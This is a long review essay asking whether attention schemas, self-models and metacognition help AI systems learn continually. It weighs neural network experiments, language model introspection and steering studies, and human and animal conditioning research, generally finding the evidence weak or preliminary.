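*Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, by Dianbo Liu and colleagues, tested schemas in two cooperative games. In GhostRun, each agent sees part of a grid, and the agents lose a point for every ghost in view and another for each step. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a maze together and share the reward.

The paper compared five designs, all trained with PPO. The baseline had only a transformer-style attention mechanism. The other four added a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one step to the next. Three of them placed it before attention, after attention or alongside it. The fifth used the recurrent network as a schema by training it to predict the output of attention, with this error:

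error = (predicted attention output − actual attention output)²

The recurrent network's state also determined which attention scores to keep and which to set to zero, so the schema partly controlled attention as well as describing it.

The schema design did best in both games, including across ten runs of GhostRun that each started from different random weights. But the paper calls its results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". Among the several versions of the schema design tested, one that based its actions on the predicted attention output was also among the best, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from controlling attention.

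The paper includes what it calls a continual learning setting, in which another ghost joins GhostRun every 50 episodes. Rewards fell for every design as ghosts were added. But this is one game getting harder rather than a series of different tasks. The paper also doesn't report how the agents did when they returned to fewer ghosts, so backward transfer can't be calculated.

### Reading another network's attention

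In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano added a similar schema to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. The network learned to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. In training, this task had a weight of 0.95, and predicting the network's own attention had a weight of 0.05.

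The researchers then froze all but the network's last two layers and trained those two on a new task, telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judging network | Observed network has a schema | Observed network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Has a schema | 80.87% | 54.58% |
| Has no schema | 70.61% | 52.78% |

A schema in the observed network made much more difference than one in the judging network. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict its own attention makes a network's attention more regular, and so easier for other networks to recognise. The schema also sets some attention scores to zero, so a simpler explanation may be that the resulting sparse patterns are easier to tell from scrambled ones.

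Schemas also helped when two networks coloured in a picture together. The pair earned points for each newly coloured pixel and lost points when both chose the same one. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged a reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 when only one had a schema and 1.76 when neither did.

Two less prominent results are more relevant to continual learning. Networks with schemas were no better at the first image-sorting task. Nor were they better at learning a second one afterwards, again with most of their weights frozen. The comparison on the second task had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed, so it can't rule out a benefit. The paper doesn't report whether the networks could still do the first task after learning the second.

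### Networks that predict their own activity

A self-model might also change the network that learns it. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* that a network trained to predict its own activity will make that activity simpler. They call this self-regularisation, because regularisation is the general term for methods that push a network towards simpler solutions.

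Their networks had to classify an input and also predict the activations of some of their own units. The training loss was:

loss = w_c × classification loss + (w_s / n) × sum over i of (â_i − a_i)²

a_i is the activation of unit i, â_i is the network's prediction of it, and n is the number of units predicted. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task matters. Suppose one unit's activation is 0 for half the images and 10 for the other half, while the network always predicts 5. The squared error is 25. Training could reduce this error by improving the prediction, or by changing the activations to 4 and 6, which lowers the error to 1 even if the prediction stays at 5.

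Premakumar and colleagues measured network complexity in two ways, after removing the outputs that made the self-predictions. One measure was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means more weights are near zero, where they have little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which can be read as the number of dimensions the trained network effectively uses. The RLCT is low when many changes to the weights leave the error almost the same. They estimated it by sampling weights close to the trained ones, because it is too hard to calculate exactly.

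| Task | Network | Accuracy with self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | Almost unchanged in most cases |
| Small colour photos | ResNet-18, a standard image network | No improvement |
| Film reviews | Simple text classifier | Slightly better |

Self-prediction lowered both measures of complexity on all three tasks, and giving it more weight usually lowered them further. Accuracy fell only slightly unless the networks had too little capacity for both self-prediction and the main task. On handwritten digits, networks with 64 or 128 hidden units failed to learn the main task properly when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50, and their RLCT estimates were also unreliable.

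The results support self-regularisation, but the only comparison was with networks that had no extra task. A different extra task, or an ordinary penalty on large weights, might have simplified the networks just as much. The networks also predicted their activations rather than their attention, so the experiment provides little evidence about attention schemas in particular.

### Possible routes to continual learning

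An attention schema could help a system select better material to learn from. Suppose the office assistant keeps confusing Northgate Ltd with Northgate Holdings because it attends mostly to the first word. A schema that represented this narrow focus could help the assistant attend to the full name and then store a more useful lesson. The ball game supports the first step, that having a schema improves control of attention. None of these experiments tests whether better control helps a system choose better material from a stream of real documents, or whether that material reduces forgetting.

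Learning new material more thoroughly can increase forgetting of earlier material, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found when they trained an ordinary network for longer on each task. The part of Graziano's proposed schema most useful for memory may be its information about how attention affects what someone will remember. An assistant with this information could predict that it will forget a rule it has only skimmed, and write the rule down. The schemas in these experiments represented the spotlight's position or the output of attention, and did not predict later recall.

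A schema might also help a model with fixed weights. Li and colleagues showed that a linear attention layer blends the tasks in its context. If a schema detected that attention was split between two tasks, it could switch off attention to the irrelevant examples. This is also untested, and labelling the tasks is a simpler alternative that already improved retention in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

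Self-regularisation might reduce forgetting by changing how a network uses its weights. If the network handled invoices with fewer weights, more would be free for expense claims, and the two skills might interfere less. But plain gradient descent would still change the weights used for invoices, so the network would also need something like EWC's penalty. Relying on fewer weights could also make forgetting worse, because changing any one of them might do more damage. Premakumar and colleagues trained each network on a single task, so their results don't show whether self-regularisation would reduce forgetting or worsen it.

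A more recent design puts a schema inside a transformer's attention mechanism. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, start from a transformer's query-key products. A small network compresses these products and matches the result to the nearest entries in a codebook, a learned list of standard patterns. Another small network turns the matching entries back into a full set of products, which the system adds to the original ones before it computes the final attention. Training lowers three errors together:

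loss = task loss + λ × (reconstruction loss + codebook loss)

The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt products are from the originals, and the codebook loss measures how poorly the entries fit. λ sets the weight of these two losses relative to the task loss. The schema here is a compressed description of current attention. The brain's schema is supposed to forecast how attention will change. The reconstruction doesn't do this, although Saxena and colleagues treat it as a prediction.

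The ASAC paper reports better accuracy and faster learning on image tasks, with preliminary evidence that ASAC also helps networks transfer what they have learned and learn from fewer examples. It also reports gains with several tasks at once. In those tests, the same images have different labels depending on the task, and the system receives an identifier for the current one. This measures whether one model can switch between tasks, not whether it retains an old task after learning a new one. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a network with an attention schema on a sequence of tasks and then retests the earlier ones.

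Such a study could reasonably start with ASAC. Saxena and colleagues expect similar tasks to share attention resources and different tasks to use separate ones. If invoices and expense claims used different codebook entries, learning to process one might interfere less with the other. But the codebook and the networks that read and write it all change throughout training, so learning new tasks could overwrite the schema along with the rest of what the model has learned.

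## Whether monitoring its own learning helps a system learn

An assistant that has to learn for a year might gain more from monitoring its own learning than from an attention schema. Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents must do this monitoring themselves to keep improving. Few experiments have tested the idea, and the closest one found no clear benefit.

### Knowledge, planning and evaluation

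Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking or learning. Liu and van der Schaar describe metacognitive learning as having two levels. The lower level learns, for example by filing invoices and taking in corrections. The upper level monitors the lower one and uses knowledge, planning and evaluation to determine how it should continue.

Metacognitive knowledge covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available. Liu and van der Schaar find some of this in language models, which can sort mathematics problems by the method each one needs and pick out training tasks that would help them. But language models also misjudge which tasks they can do and which tools they have. People make systematic mistakes about their own abilities too.

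In planning, the system uses this knowledge to decide what to learn next and how, including whether to store a lesson in its weights or in external memory.

Evaluation means checking whether the plan is working. If the office assistant detects that it sent a Northgate invoice to the wrong account, it is evaluating its work. If it detects that ten such corrections have not lowered its error rate, and asks for training instead of writing another note, it is evaluating its learning.

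Some invented numbers show how the three parts fit together.

| Skill | Accuracy now | Gain from the last 100 practice examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 95% | 0 points |
| Expense claims | 70% | 6 points |
| Scheduling | 50% | 0 points |

A rule that always picks the weakest skill would have the assistant spend all its time practising scheduling, where practice no longer helps. A planner that also tracks progress would choose expense claims instead. Evaluation might then lead the assistant to try a different way of learning scheduling.

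### Who controls the loop

A programmer could write the rule for choosing expense claims in a few lines of code. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition extrinsic when people fix such rules in advance, and intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions itself as it learns. People build and instruct every agent, so the distinction depends on who is in control during learning.

Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why fixed loops eventually stop working. A procedure that suits one kind of work may not suit another. For example, training a model on its own successful answers works in mathematics, where a program can check them, but wouldn't teach fine motor skills. An agent can also outgrow its procedure. If it marks its own work, improvement slows once it gets better at producing answers than at judging them.

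Two of their examples show how much a system can learn with a fixed loop. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model attempts problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. People designed the whole loop, and the model doesn't track its own progress, but it still learns to solve harder problems. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of what it can do, chooses its next goals, and saves each new skill as a small program. It outperformed agents that followed a curriculum designed by experts, although its method for learning each skill was fixed.

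STaR improves without intrinsic metacognition, so it is a counterexample to the strongest reading of "require". Liu and van der Schaar have a better case that relying on a fixed loop is impractical, because people would have to redesign it whenever the work changed, but they acknowledge that this still needs systematic study. Voyager's result supports the weakest reading, that choosing its own goals helps an agent learn, at least in Minecraft.

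Even an agent that revises its own learning strategy needs some procedure for revising it, so part of the learning process has to come from outside at the start. Liu and van der Schaar prefer to divide the work between people and agents rather than give agents full control, warning that an agent left alone could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want.

Better planning also wouldn't prevent catastrophic forgetting. The agent would still need something like replay or a penalty on large changes, which Liu and van der Schaar regard as partial solutions.

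### Self-monitoring in a changing world

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested whether self-monitoring helps small agents survive. Each agent lives on a ring with five food sources and two predators. It gains one point for eating, loses five when a predator catches it, and loses more while it is inside a moving danger zone. Its network has three layers that react at different speeds, and Xie added three modules to monitor them.

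| Module | What it computes | How the integrated design uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Confidence, uncertainty, surprise, and how much attention each layer should get | Low confidence increases exploration, and high surprise makes the layers share information |
| Temporal self-model | The agent's own internal state five steps ahead | The part that chooses actions reads the prediction |
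| Subjective duration | How much seems to be happening | It adjusts how much later rewards count, as in the add-on design |

In the add-on design, the agent receives the modules' outputs alongside its other inputs and can learn to ignore them. In the integrated design, the agent's behaviour depends on these outputs. For example, the design multiplies the usual reward for exploring by (1.5 − confidence), so a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 doubles the multiplier from 0.6 to 1.2.

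Xie trained 20 agents of each design, starting each from different random weights, and scored them by food eaten per death over the whole training run. After 10,000 steps in the standard world, agents with add-on modules scored 0.75 and those without scored 0.74.

A second, non-stationary world should have given self-monitoring more chance to help. Its predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of its food was poisonous but looked like the rest, and the agents' observations were noisy. These are the average scores after 50,000 steps.

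| Design | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Larger network without modules | 1.18 |
| Integrated modules | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| Add-on modules | 0.90 |

Xie compared the designs using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. For the integrated and add-on designs, this gives 0.18 / 0.29 = 0.62, a medium to large effect. The p-value was 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

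The integrated design's advantage over having no modules was much smaller (d = 0.15, p = 0.67). A small benefit is still possible, because a test with 20 agents per design would miss a real effect of that size more than nine times in ten. But the larger network did at least as well without any self-monitoring, and the integrated design gives the action-choosing part twice as many inputs. Xie therefore can't tell whether any benefit came from the modules' information or from the extra capacity. The integrated design may mainly have avoided the harm that ignored modules seem to cause, though that harm wasn't statistically significant either.

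The add-on modules failed because their outputs hardly changed. Confidence stayed almost constant throughout training, and the division of attention between layers didn't shift even when the agent died. When Xie changed the confidence value by 0.5, the agent's choices stayed almost the same. Xie thinks this is because the modules compute their outputs from the agent's internal state, which already contains the same information. The attention schema may have worked better in Wilterson and Graziano's ball game because it supplied information that was hard to work out from the screen.

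Xie also tried integrating one signal at a time. The self-model's predictions alone gave a score of 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence and 0.94 for surprise. The self-model seems to contribute most, but none of these scores differed significantly from that of the full integrated design.

The changing world is still a weak test of continual learning. The predators repeat the same cycle roughly 100 times in 50,000 steps, so an agent never has to keep an old skill through a long period of different work. Xie didn't test retention, and suggests future research on continual learning under distribution shift, where the kind of data changes over time.

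### Removing the self-model from a trained agent

Another way to find out what a self-model does is to remove it, as Phua (2025) did with agents in small grid worlds in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*. The agents learned by imitating a program that always gave the right action.

In the first experiment, an agent received a noisy cue and reported which of two types the cue was. On half the trials, it also reported its confidence. The agent had a workspace, a small memory with four slots. A self-model took in the workspace, the agent's running state and its intended action. The confidence score came only from the self-model, while the agent used the workspace directly to choose its actions.

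Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros, without retraining the agent. Average accuracy across 20 agents hardly changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%. Before this, there was a 92% chance that an agent would be more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on an incorrect one. Afterwards this fell to 50%, the same as guessing, because the agent gave a confidence of about 0.54 every time.

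Much of this result was inevitable because the agent's actions didn't pass through the self-model, which was the only source of its confidence. The experiment still shows that a system can do a task well without being able to tell when it is right, but it can't show how much a self-model matters in a system whose actions depend on it.

Removing the workspace hurt performance far more. In a second experiment, agents with no self-model had to remember two cues and report both. The workspace served as a memory, and the agents succeeded 99.5% of the time with four slots, 28.1% with two and never with none. The design partly guaranteed this result too, because Phua had made the workspace the only route for information about the cues.

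A third experiment, in which Phua added random noise to the workspace, is weak evidence that a self-model could matter during training. Agents without a self-model dropped to 75% accuracy when the noise was only 4% as strong as the signal. Agents built with one stayed above 80% even when the noise was 50% as strong, and remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off. Phua concludes that the robustness comes from the broader design and training of these agents. Learning to judge confidence may have changed the rest of the network, much as self-prediction simplified the networks in Premakumar and colleagues' experiments.

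None of Phua's agents learned anything after losing a part, so the results don't show whether poor confidence judgements slow later learning. They plausibly could, because if the office assistant were equally confident about every invoice, it couldn't choose which to send for checking and would get fewer useful corrections.

### What language models can detect in themselves

Large language models may monitor themselves without a module added for it, but it is hard to find out by asking them. Their training text contains many examples of people reflecting on their thoughts (Axios, *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection*, 2025), so a model could convincingly describe its inner workings without examining them.

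Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's internal state and asking about it:

1. The researcher records the model's activations as it reads text in capital letters, and again as it reads similar text without them. Subtracting one from the other leaves a pattern that represents capital letters.
2. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject a thought into its processing.
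3. On some trials, the researcher adds the pattern to the model's activations.
4. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when the researcher injected it at the right layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the models never claimed to detect one. When a model succeeded, it reported the injection before its text had been affected, so it couldn't have detected the injection by reading its own output.

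In another test, the researcher put an odd word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer. The model usually said the word was an accident. If the researcher also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as its own. The model therefore seems to consult its earlier internal state when judging whether it meant to say something. An assistant that learns from mistakes could use this ability to tell which were its own.

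Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the details of their reports. To count as introspection, Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, depend on the state it describes, not come from reading the model's earlier output, and rest on an internal representation of being in that state. The study provides only indirect evidence for the last condition. The models tested are over a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

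In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a global workspace in Claude. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a small set of information that a person can report, reason about and use flexibly, while most processing remains inaccessible. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers measured how much each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which they call the J-space.

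According to Anthropic, Claude can use a concept in the J-space for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, the model can recall France's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities with the human workspace. They wrote their commentary after several exchanges with Lindsey, while Anthropic was still revising its report.

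These findings are weaker evidence about self-monitoring than about access to information. The method selects concepts by their effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. The concept "France" is information about the world, and although a workspace could also hold information about the model's own state, it doesn't have to, as Phua's agents without a self-model illustrate.

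### Whether language models monitor their attention

In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues write that the most advanced language models can "self-monitor and adjust attention during tasks". They cite *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), but that study doesn't test attention.

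Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter to help a frozen language model describe its own activations. They asked the model about a topic, recorded its activations and passed them through the adapter. They inserted the result into a new prompt in place of a word, then asked the model what that word meant. With the adapter, its description matched the topic about 94% of the time, up from about 1% without training. For example, after a question about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", it answered "backpropagation".

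This shows that a model can put into words some of the information in its own activations. But someone has to extract the activations and feed them back in, with an adapter trained on labelled examples to translate them, and none of this happens when a model does ordinary office work.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing attention. They distracted the language model Llama-3.3-70B by constantly pushing its activations towards an unrelated topic. In one example, they asked it how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

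The model restarted its answer in 7.4% of distracted responses and improved it in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved their answers in less than 1% of distracted responses. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without the distraction. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 internal features associated with these corrections, and switching them off cut restarts by a quarter.

A control experiment suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers copied the beginning of each distracted answer into the same model without the distraction. The undistracted model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the distracted model in the matched test, and about 95% of the undistracted model's restarts improved the answer. So reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction, even if the model detects nothing about its internal state. This kind of self-correction would fail Lindsey's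 third condition.

It is harder to explain how the model then stays on topic while the distraction continues. The researchers measured how relevant its writing was under three conditions.

| Text before the distracted continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Ordinary on-topic text of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism, or the wording of the correction might be more helpful to read. McKenzie and colleagues, who include Graziano, call the parallel with attention schema theory "suggestive rather than tight".

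### From monitoring to lasting learning

Monitoring can improve a system's work in progress, but it doesn't produce lasting learning by itself. Suppose the office assistant starts writing about the wrong client halfway through a report, then notices the mistake and corrects it. Unless the correction is saved in its weights or notes, it is just as likely to make the same mistake tomorrow.

When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. An assistant that saved this short instruction as a note and read it at the start of every session could keep the benefit without changing its weights. The researchers didn't test this, and they warn that the instruction may just make the model more likely to write phrases that restart an answer.

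Changing the weights doesn't guarantee better monitoring either. McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They tried only one training method and suggest that training the model while it is being distracted might work better.

Self-monitoring is most likely to help with choosing what to store. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that writing useful notes depends on distinguishing new lessons from old knowledge. Lindsey found that models had a related ability to copy out a sentence correctly while separately reporting a thought the researcher had injected. But Lindsey didn't ask the models to write notes, and didn't test whether a fresh copy of the model could learn from such notes.

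## What human and animal learning shows about the need for awareness

Experiments on machines have so far given little evidence that continual learning needs a self-model, but there is also an argument from human abilities. *What LLMs lack* argues that language models are weak at eight abilities that require consciousness in humans, including memory, learning and combining knowledge from different areas, and takes this weakness as a sign of what the models are missing.

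### The argument from human abilities

The essay's main example is a driver who takes a familiar route and arrives with no memory of the trip. It argues that she was thinking about something else, so she wasn't conscious of the drive and formed no memory of it. It connects this to theories in which consciousness combines information into a coherent whole, and gives two reasons why transformers combine information badly. A model predicts the next token from a vector of a few thousand numbers, whereas the brain networks that hold conscious information probably contain hundreds of millions of neurons. A model's information is also split between tokens, which, according to the essay, is why some models that can beat you at chess can't teach you the game.

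The driving example suggests that people must be conscious of an event to recall it later, but the driver may still have learned something, such as how a new car's brakes respond. The comparison of sizes is also misleading, because a transformer's attention uses the vectors of many earlier tokens in every layer.

One reader replied that short-term memory and learning don't really require conscious attention, and that conscious attention mostly isn't the same as subjective experience. The reader thought "cognitive control" was a better name for what many of these abilities share, and said models had been improving at it. Models have since improved at learning from practice too, as Epoch AI's board game shows. Either they have become more conscious, or at least some of their earlier weakness had a cause other than a lack of consciousness.

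In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) define intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly, with little experience, prior knowledge or built-in structure. They compare three theories of what consciousness does. In global workspace theory, consciousness shares selected information between parts of the brain. In information generation theory, it produces coherent imagined experiences, and in attention schema theory, it helps attention adapt to new situations. They argue that all three functions would help with learning a wide range of skills.

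Juliani and colleagues limit their claim to access consciousness, which covers the information a person is aware of and can report, and leave out subjective experience. They find that AI systems with parts of the mechanisms linked to access consciousness can generalise better than similar systems without them. This supports a "need" for such functions in the weak sense that they help. The finding is stronger evidence about learning new skills quickly than about keeping old ones.

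### Learning across a gap

The best-known evidence that some learning requires awareness comes from eyeblink conditioning. A person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye. After enough repetitions, she responds to the tone by blinking before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff comes. In trace conditioning, the tone stops 500 to 1,000 milliseconds before the puff, so her brain has to connect the puff to a sound that has already ended.

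*Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (Clark and Squire, 1998) compared healthy volunteers with amnesic patients who had damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, which people need to form conscious memories of facts and events. The patients learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed to learn trace conditioning. The study also tested whether people had become aware of how the tone and puff were related in time. Among the volunteers, awareness made no difference to delay conditioning, but only those who were aware learned trace conditioning.

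Clark's slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, list only four amnesic patients and at most seven volunteers in each aware or unaware group. They also describe a later study with 20 people on each procedure, in which the correlation between awareness and blinking was 0.49 for trace conditioning and −0.13 for delay. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference between the correlations at least that large about 5% of the time.

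Other laboratories have usually found that awareness matters for both delay and trace conditioning. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (Lovibond, 2013) reports a test of 166 students. The students had to match the volume of a tone to that of a spoken letter, which disguised the link between the tone and the air puff. They then answered five questions about that link, and those who got at least four right counted as aware. The aware students showed stronger conditioning, and the relationship between awareness and conditioning was about as strong for delay as for trace.

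The 52 students who counted as unaware also seemed to learn a little (p = 0.055). But when the researchers lowered the pass mark for awareness from four to three, the 37 students who still counted as unaware showed no clear sign of learning. Some of the original 52 had probably known about the link.

Such mistakes can easily make learning look unconscious. Suppose 70 out of 100 people know the rule, and a questionnaire misses one in ten of them. The "unaware" group then contains 37 people, 7 of whom know the rule. If those 7 blink at the tone 40 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, and the other 30 have learned nothing, the group's average rises by about 8 points.

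A correlation can also mislead in the other direction, because people might become aware of the rule by noticing themselves blink. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016) therefore changed people's awareness directly in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*. Their participants did two tasks at once, one with coloured shapes and the other with tones and air puffs. In three groups of 20, one shape always came just before the puff, and these groups differed only in their instructions. In a fourth group, the shapes did not predict the puff. All four groups went through the delay procedure, for which Clark and Squire had found awareness unimportant.

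| Instructions | Aware afterwards | Extra blinking at the paired shape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a link | 9 of 20 | No clear difference from the fourth group |
| The two tasks are related | 16 of 20 | Grew during training |
| This shape comes before the puff | 20 of 20 | Large from the start |

This is better evidence that awareness affects conditioning, but people who know what is coming might also blink on purpose. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* (2023) reports that deliberate blinks can look conditioned. Weidemann and colleagues removed blinks that seemed voluntary, using a common method that some researchers question. They found no clear learning among the 15 unaware people in the first two groups, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest amount. Anyone who thinks all conditioning depends on awareness must also explain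 how amnesic patients learned the delay procedure normally.

### Seeing a cue and knowing a rule

Someone can be aware of a cue without being aware of what it predicts. Graziano's group has tested both kinds of awareness, because attention schema theory predicts that people have less control over their attention to things they aren't aware of.

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, briefly showed a white spot on one side of a screen, followed by rings that could hide it. People reported seeing the spot on 80% of trials when the rings came late and 30% when they came at once. The researchers then measured how much faster people responded to a target on the same side as the spot. The spot drew attention whether or not people were aware of it, but the effect stayed fairly steady over about 600 milliseconds when they were aware of it and varied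 much more when they weren't.

The experiment had 75 participants, with a different group of 15 at each of five delays. The variation is therefore between groups, and the experiment didn't follow anyone's attention over time. Webb and colleagues say that confirming such predictions doesn't prove the theory. The experiment also tested control of attention rather than learning.

In *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) added a rule to learn. A red ring appeared briefly, and half a second later a tilted line appeared nearby. On 70% of trials, the line was on one particular side of the ring. The researchers explained this rule to 28 people, who responded 8.9 milliseconds faster when the line was on the likely side than on the other side.

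Another 25 people saw the ring but got no explanation. When the researchers questioned them after about ten minutes of trials, none reported noticing the rule. Yet they responded 10.4 milliseconds faster on the likely side, so they had learned to use it. When a mask hid the ring, the learned effect weakened. These results suggest that people needed to be aware of the cue but not of the rule they were learning. The questions were spoken, though, and someone with a vague suspicion might not have mentioned it.

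In continual learning, rules also change. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, showed people arrows that pointed towards the coming target on 75% of trials in one block and 25% in another. Hidden arrows still affected how fast people responded, but people adapted to the reversal, and in a second experiment to changes in the arrows' reliability, only when they were aware of the arrows.

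This is some of the best human evidence that awareness matters when the world changes. But hiding an arrow may weaken the signal the brain receives, so the lack of awareness may not be what prevented learning. Travers and colleagues also studied only rapid learning over a few trials. They cite earlier work by Pessiglione and colleagues in which people learned to respond more often to a rewarded symbol they couldn't consciously see.

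### Lasting learning without conscious memory

Amnesic patients show that people can keep a skill without remembering how they learned it. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, which left him unable to form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember doing the task before.

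People can also learn a sequence without noticing it. In a 1987 experiment by Nissen and Bullemer, people pressed a key under whichever of four lights came on. The lights repeated a sequence of ten positions, and people responded faster as they learned it. Amnesic patients also got faster, without noticing the repetition. When healthy people had to count tones at the same time, they failed to learn the sequence, so this kind of learning may need attention even if it doesn't need awareness of the pattern.

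The disputes about questionnaires apply here too, and Travers and colleagues call implicit learning a somewhat contentious topic. Amnesia left Molaison with no later memory of tracing the star, but he still experienced it, since he was awake and could see the star as he traced. His case shows that lasting skill doesn't require a conscious memory of practising, but he may still have needed to be conscious while he practised.

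Animal experiments come closer to ruling out awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019) describes experiments in which rats with severed spinal cords learned to avoid electric shocks to their legs, although information about the shocks couldn't reach their brains. Unless the spinal cord has experiences of its own, this was learning without awareness.

The sea slug *Aplysia* has only about 20,000 nerve cells. In 1981, Carew, Walters and Kandel paired a light touch on its siphon, a small breathing tube, with a shock to its tail. Within 15 trials, the slug withdrew more strongly from the touch, and the effect lasted several days. Nobody knows for certain that a sea slug has no experiences, but its nervous system is far simpler than those consciousness researchers usually consider.

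All of this learning is narrow. An assistant learning an office job would need to learn much more flexibly than a slug learning to withdraw from a touch, and more flexible learning might still need awareness.

### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that one flexible kind of learning is a sign of consciousness. They call it unlimited associative learning, and Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features:

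- The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell.
- The combination can be new to the animal.
- The animal can build chains of associations. For example, after learning that the object stings, it can learn that a certain flower predicts the object.
- It can connect events separated by a gap, as in trace conditioning.
- It can quickly change how good or bad something seems when circumstances change.

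Birch and colleagues argue that a living thing needs a set of abilities for unlimited associative learning, including selective attention, combining information over time, and distinguishing itself from the world. They think these abilities are jointly sufficient for consciousness in living things, so an animal with unlimited associative learning is conscious on their account, but an animal without it may be conscious too. They conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have this kind of learning, whereas *Aplysia* probably doesn't.

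The theory predicts that people can't learn in this way about something they aren't conscious of. Birch wrote in 2019 that nobody had directly tested this. In one study that came close, people learned to associate a picture they couldn't consciously see with an electric shock. The picture was new and had many features, but people didn't have to build a chain of associations. Birch knew of no evidence either way on whether people can build such chains with unseen stimuli. He added that even if unconscious learning of this kind is possible, consciousness might make it faster or more reliable.

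An AI office assistant that learned all year would need several of the same abilities, such as linking events over time and revising old associations. But the theory doesn't imply that the assistant would be conscious. Birch and colleagues accept that people might design AI with unlimited associative learning and few or none of the usual signs of consciousness. Their claim is about how such learning first evolved, whereas conscious people would have designed the AI.

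### From human awareness to a machine's self-model

Even if people need awareness for a task, a machine may be able to do it another way. A short program could learn the trace rule by saving the time of the last tone and counting how often a puff follows within a second, and hardly anyone would think it was conscious. The office assistant may have to connect a correction from January with an invoice from December, and it can use a saved note to do so.

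The human evidence may not show that awareness causes learning in people. Trace conditioning and conscious memory both depend on the hippocampus, so damage to it could disrupt both without either causing the other. The experiment with different instructions provides better evidence, but telling people a rule is also a very efficient way to teach it. A machine can get the same benefit from reading the rule in its context window.

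Awareness also differs from having a self-model. A person who knows that a tone comes before a puff of air knows something about the world. Birch and colleagues reject theories in which consciousness requires a system to represent its own mental states. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires an animal to distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events, but they don't argue that consciousness itself requires this. Making that distinction takes a simple self-model in the broad sense, but the model needn't describe the animal's attention.

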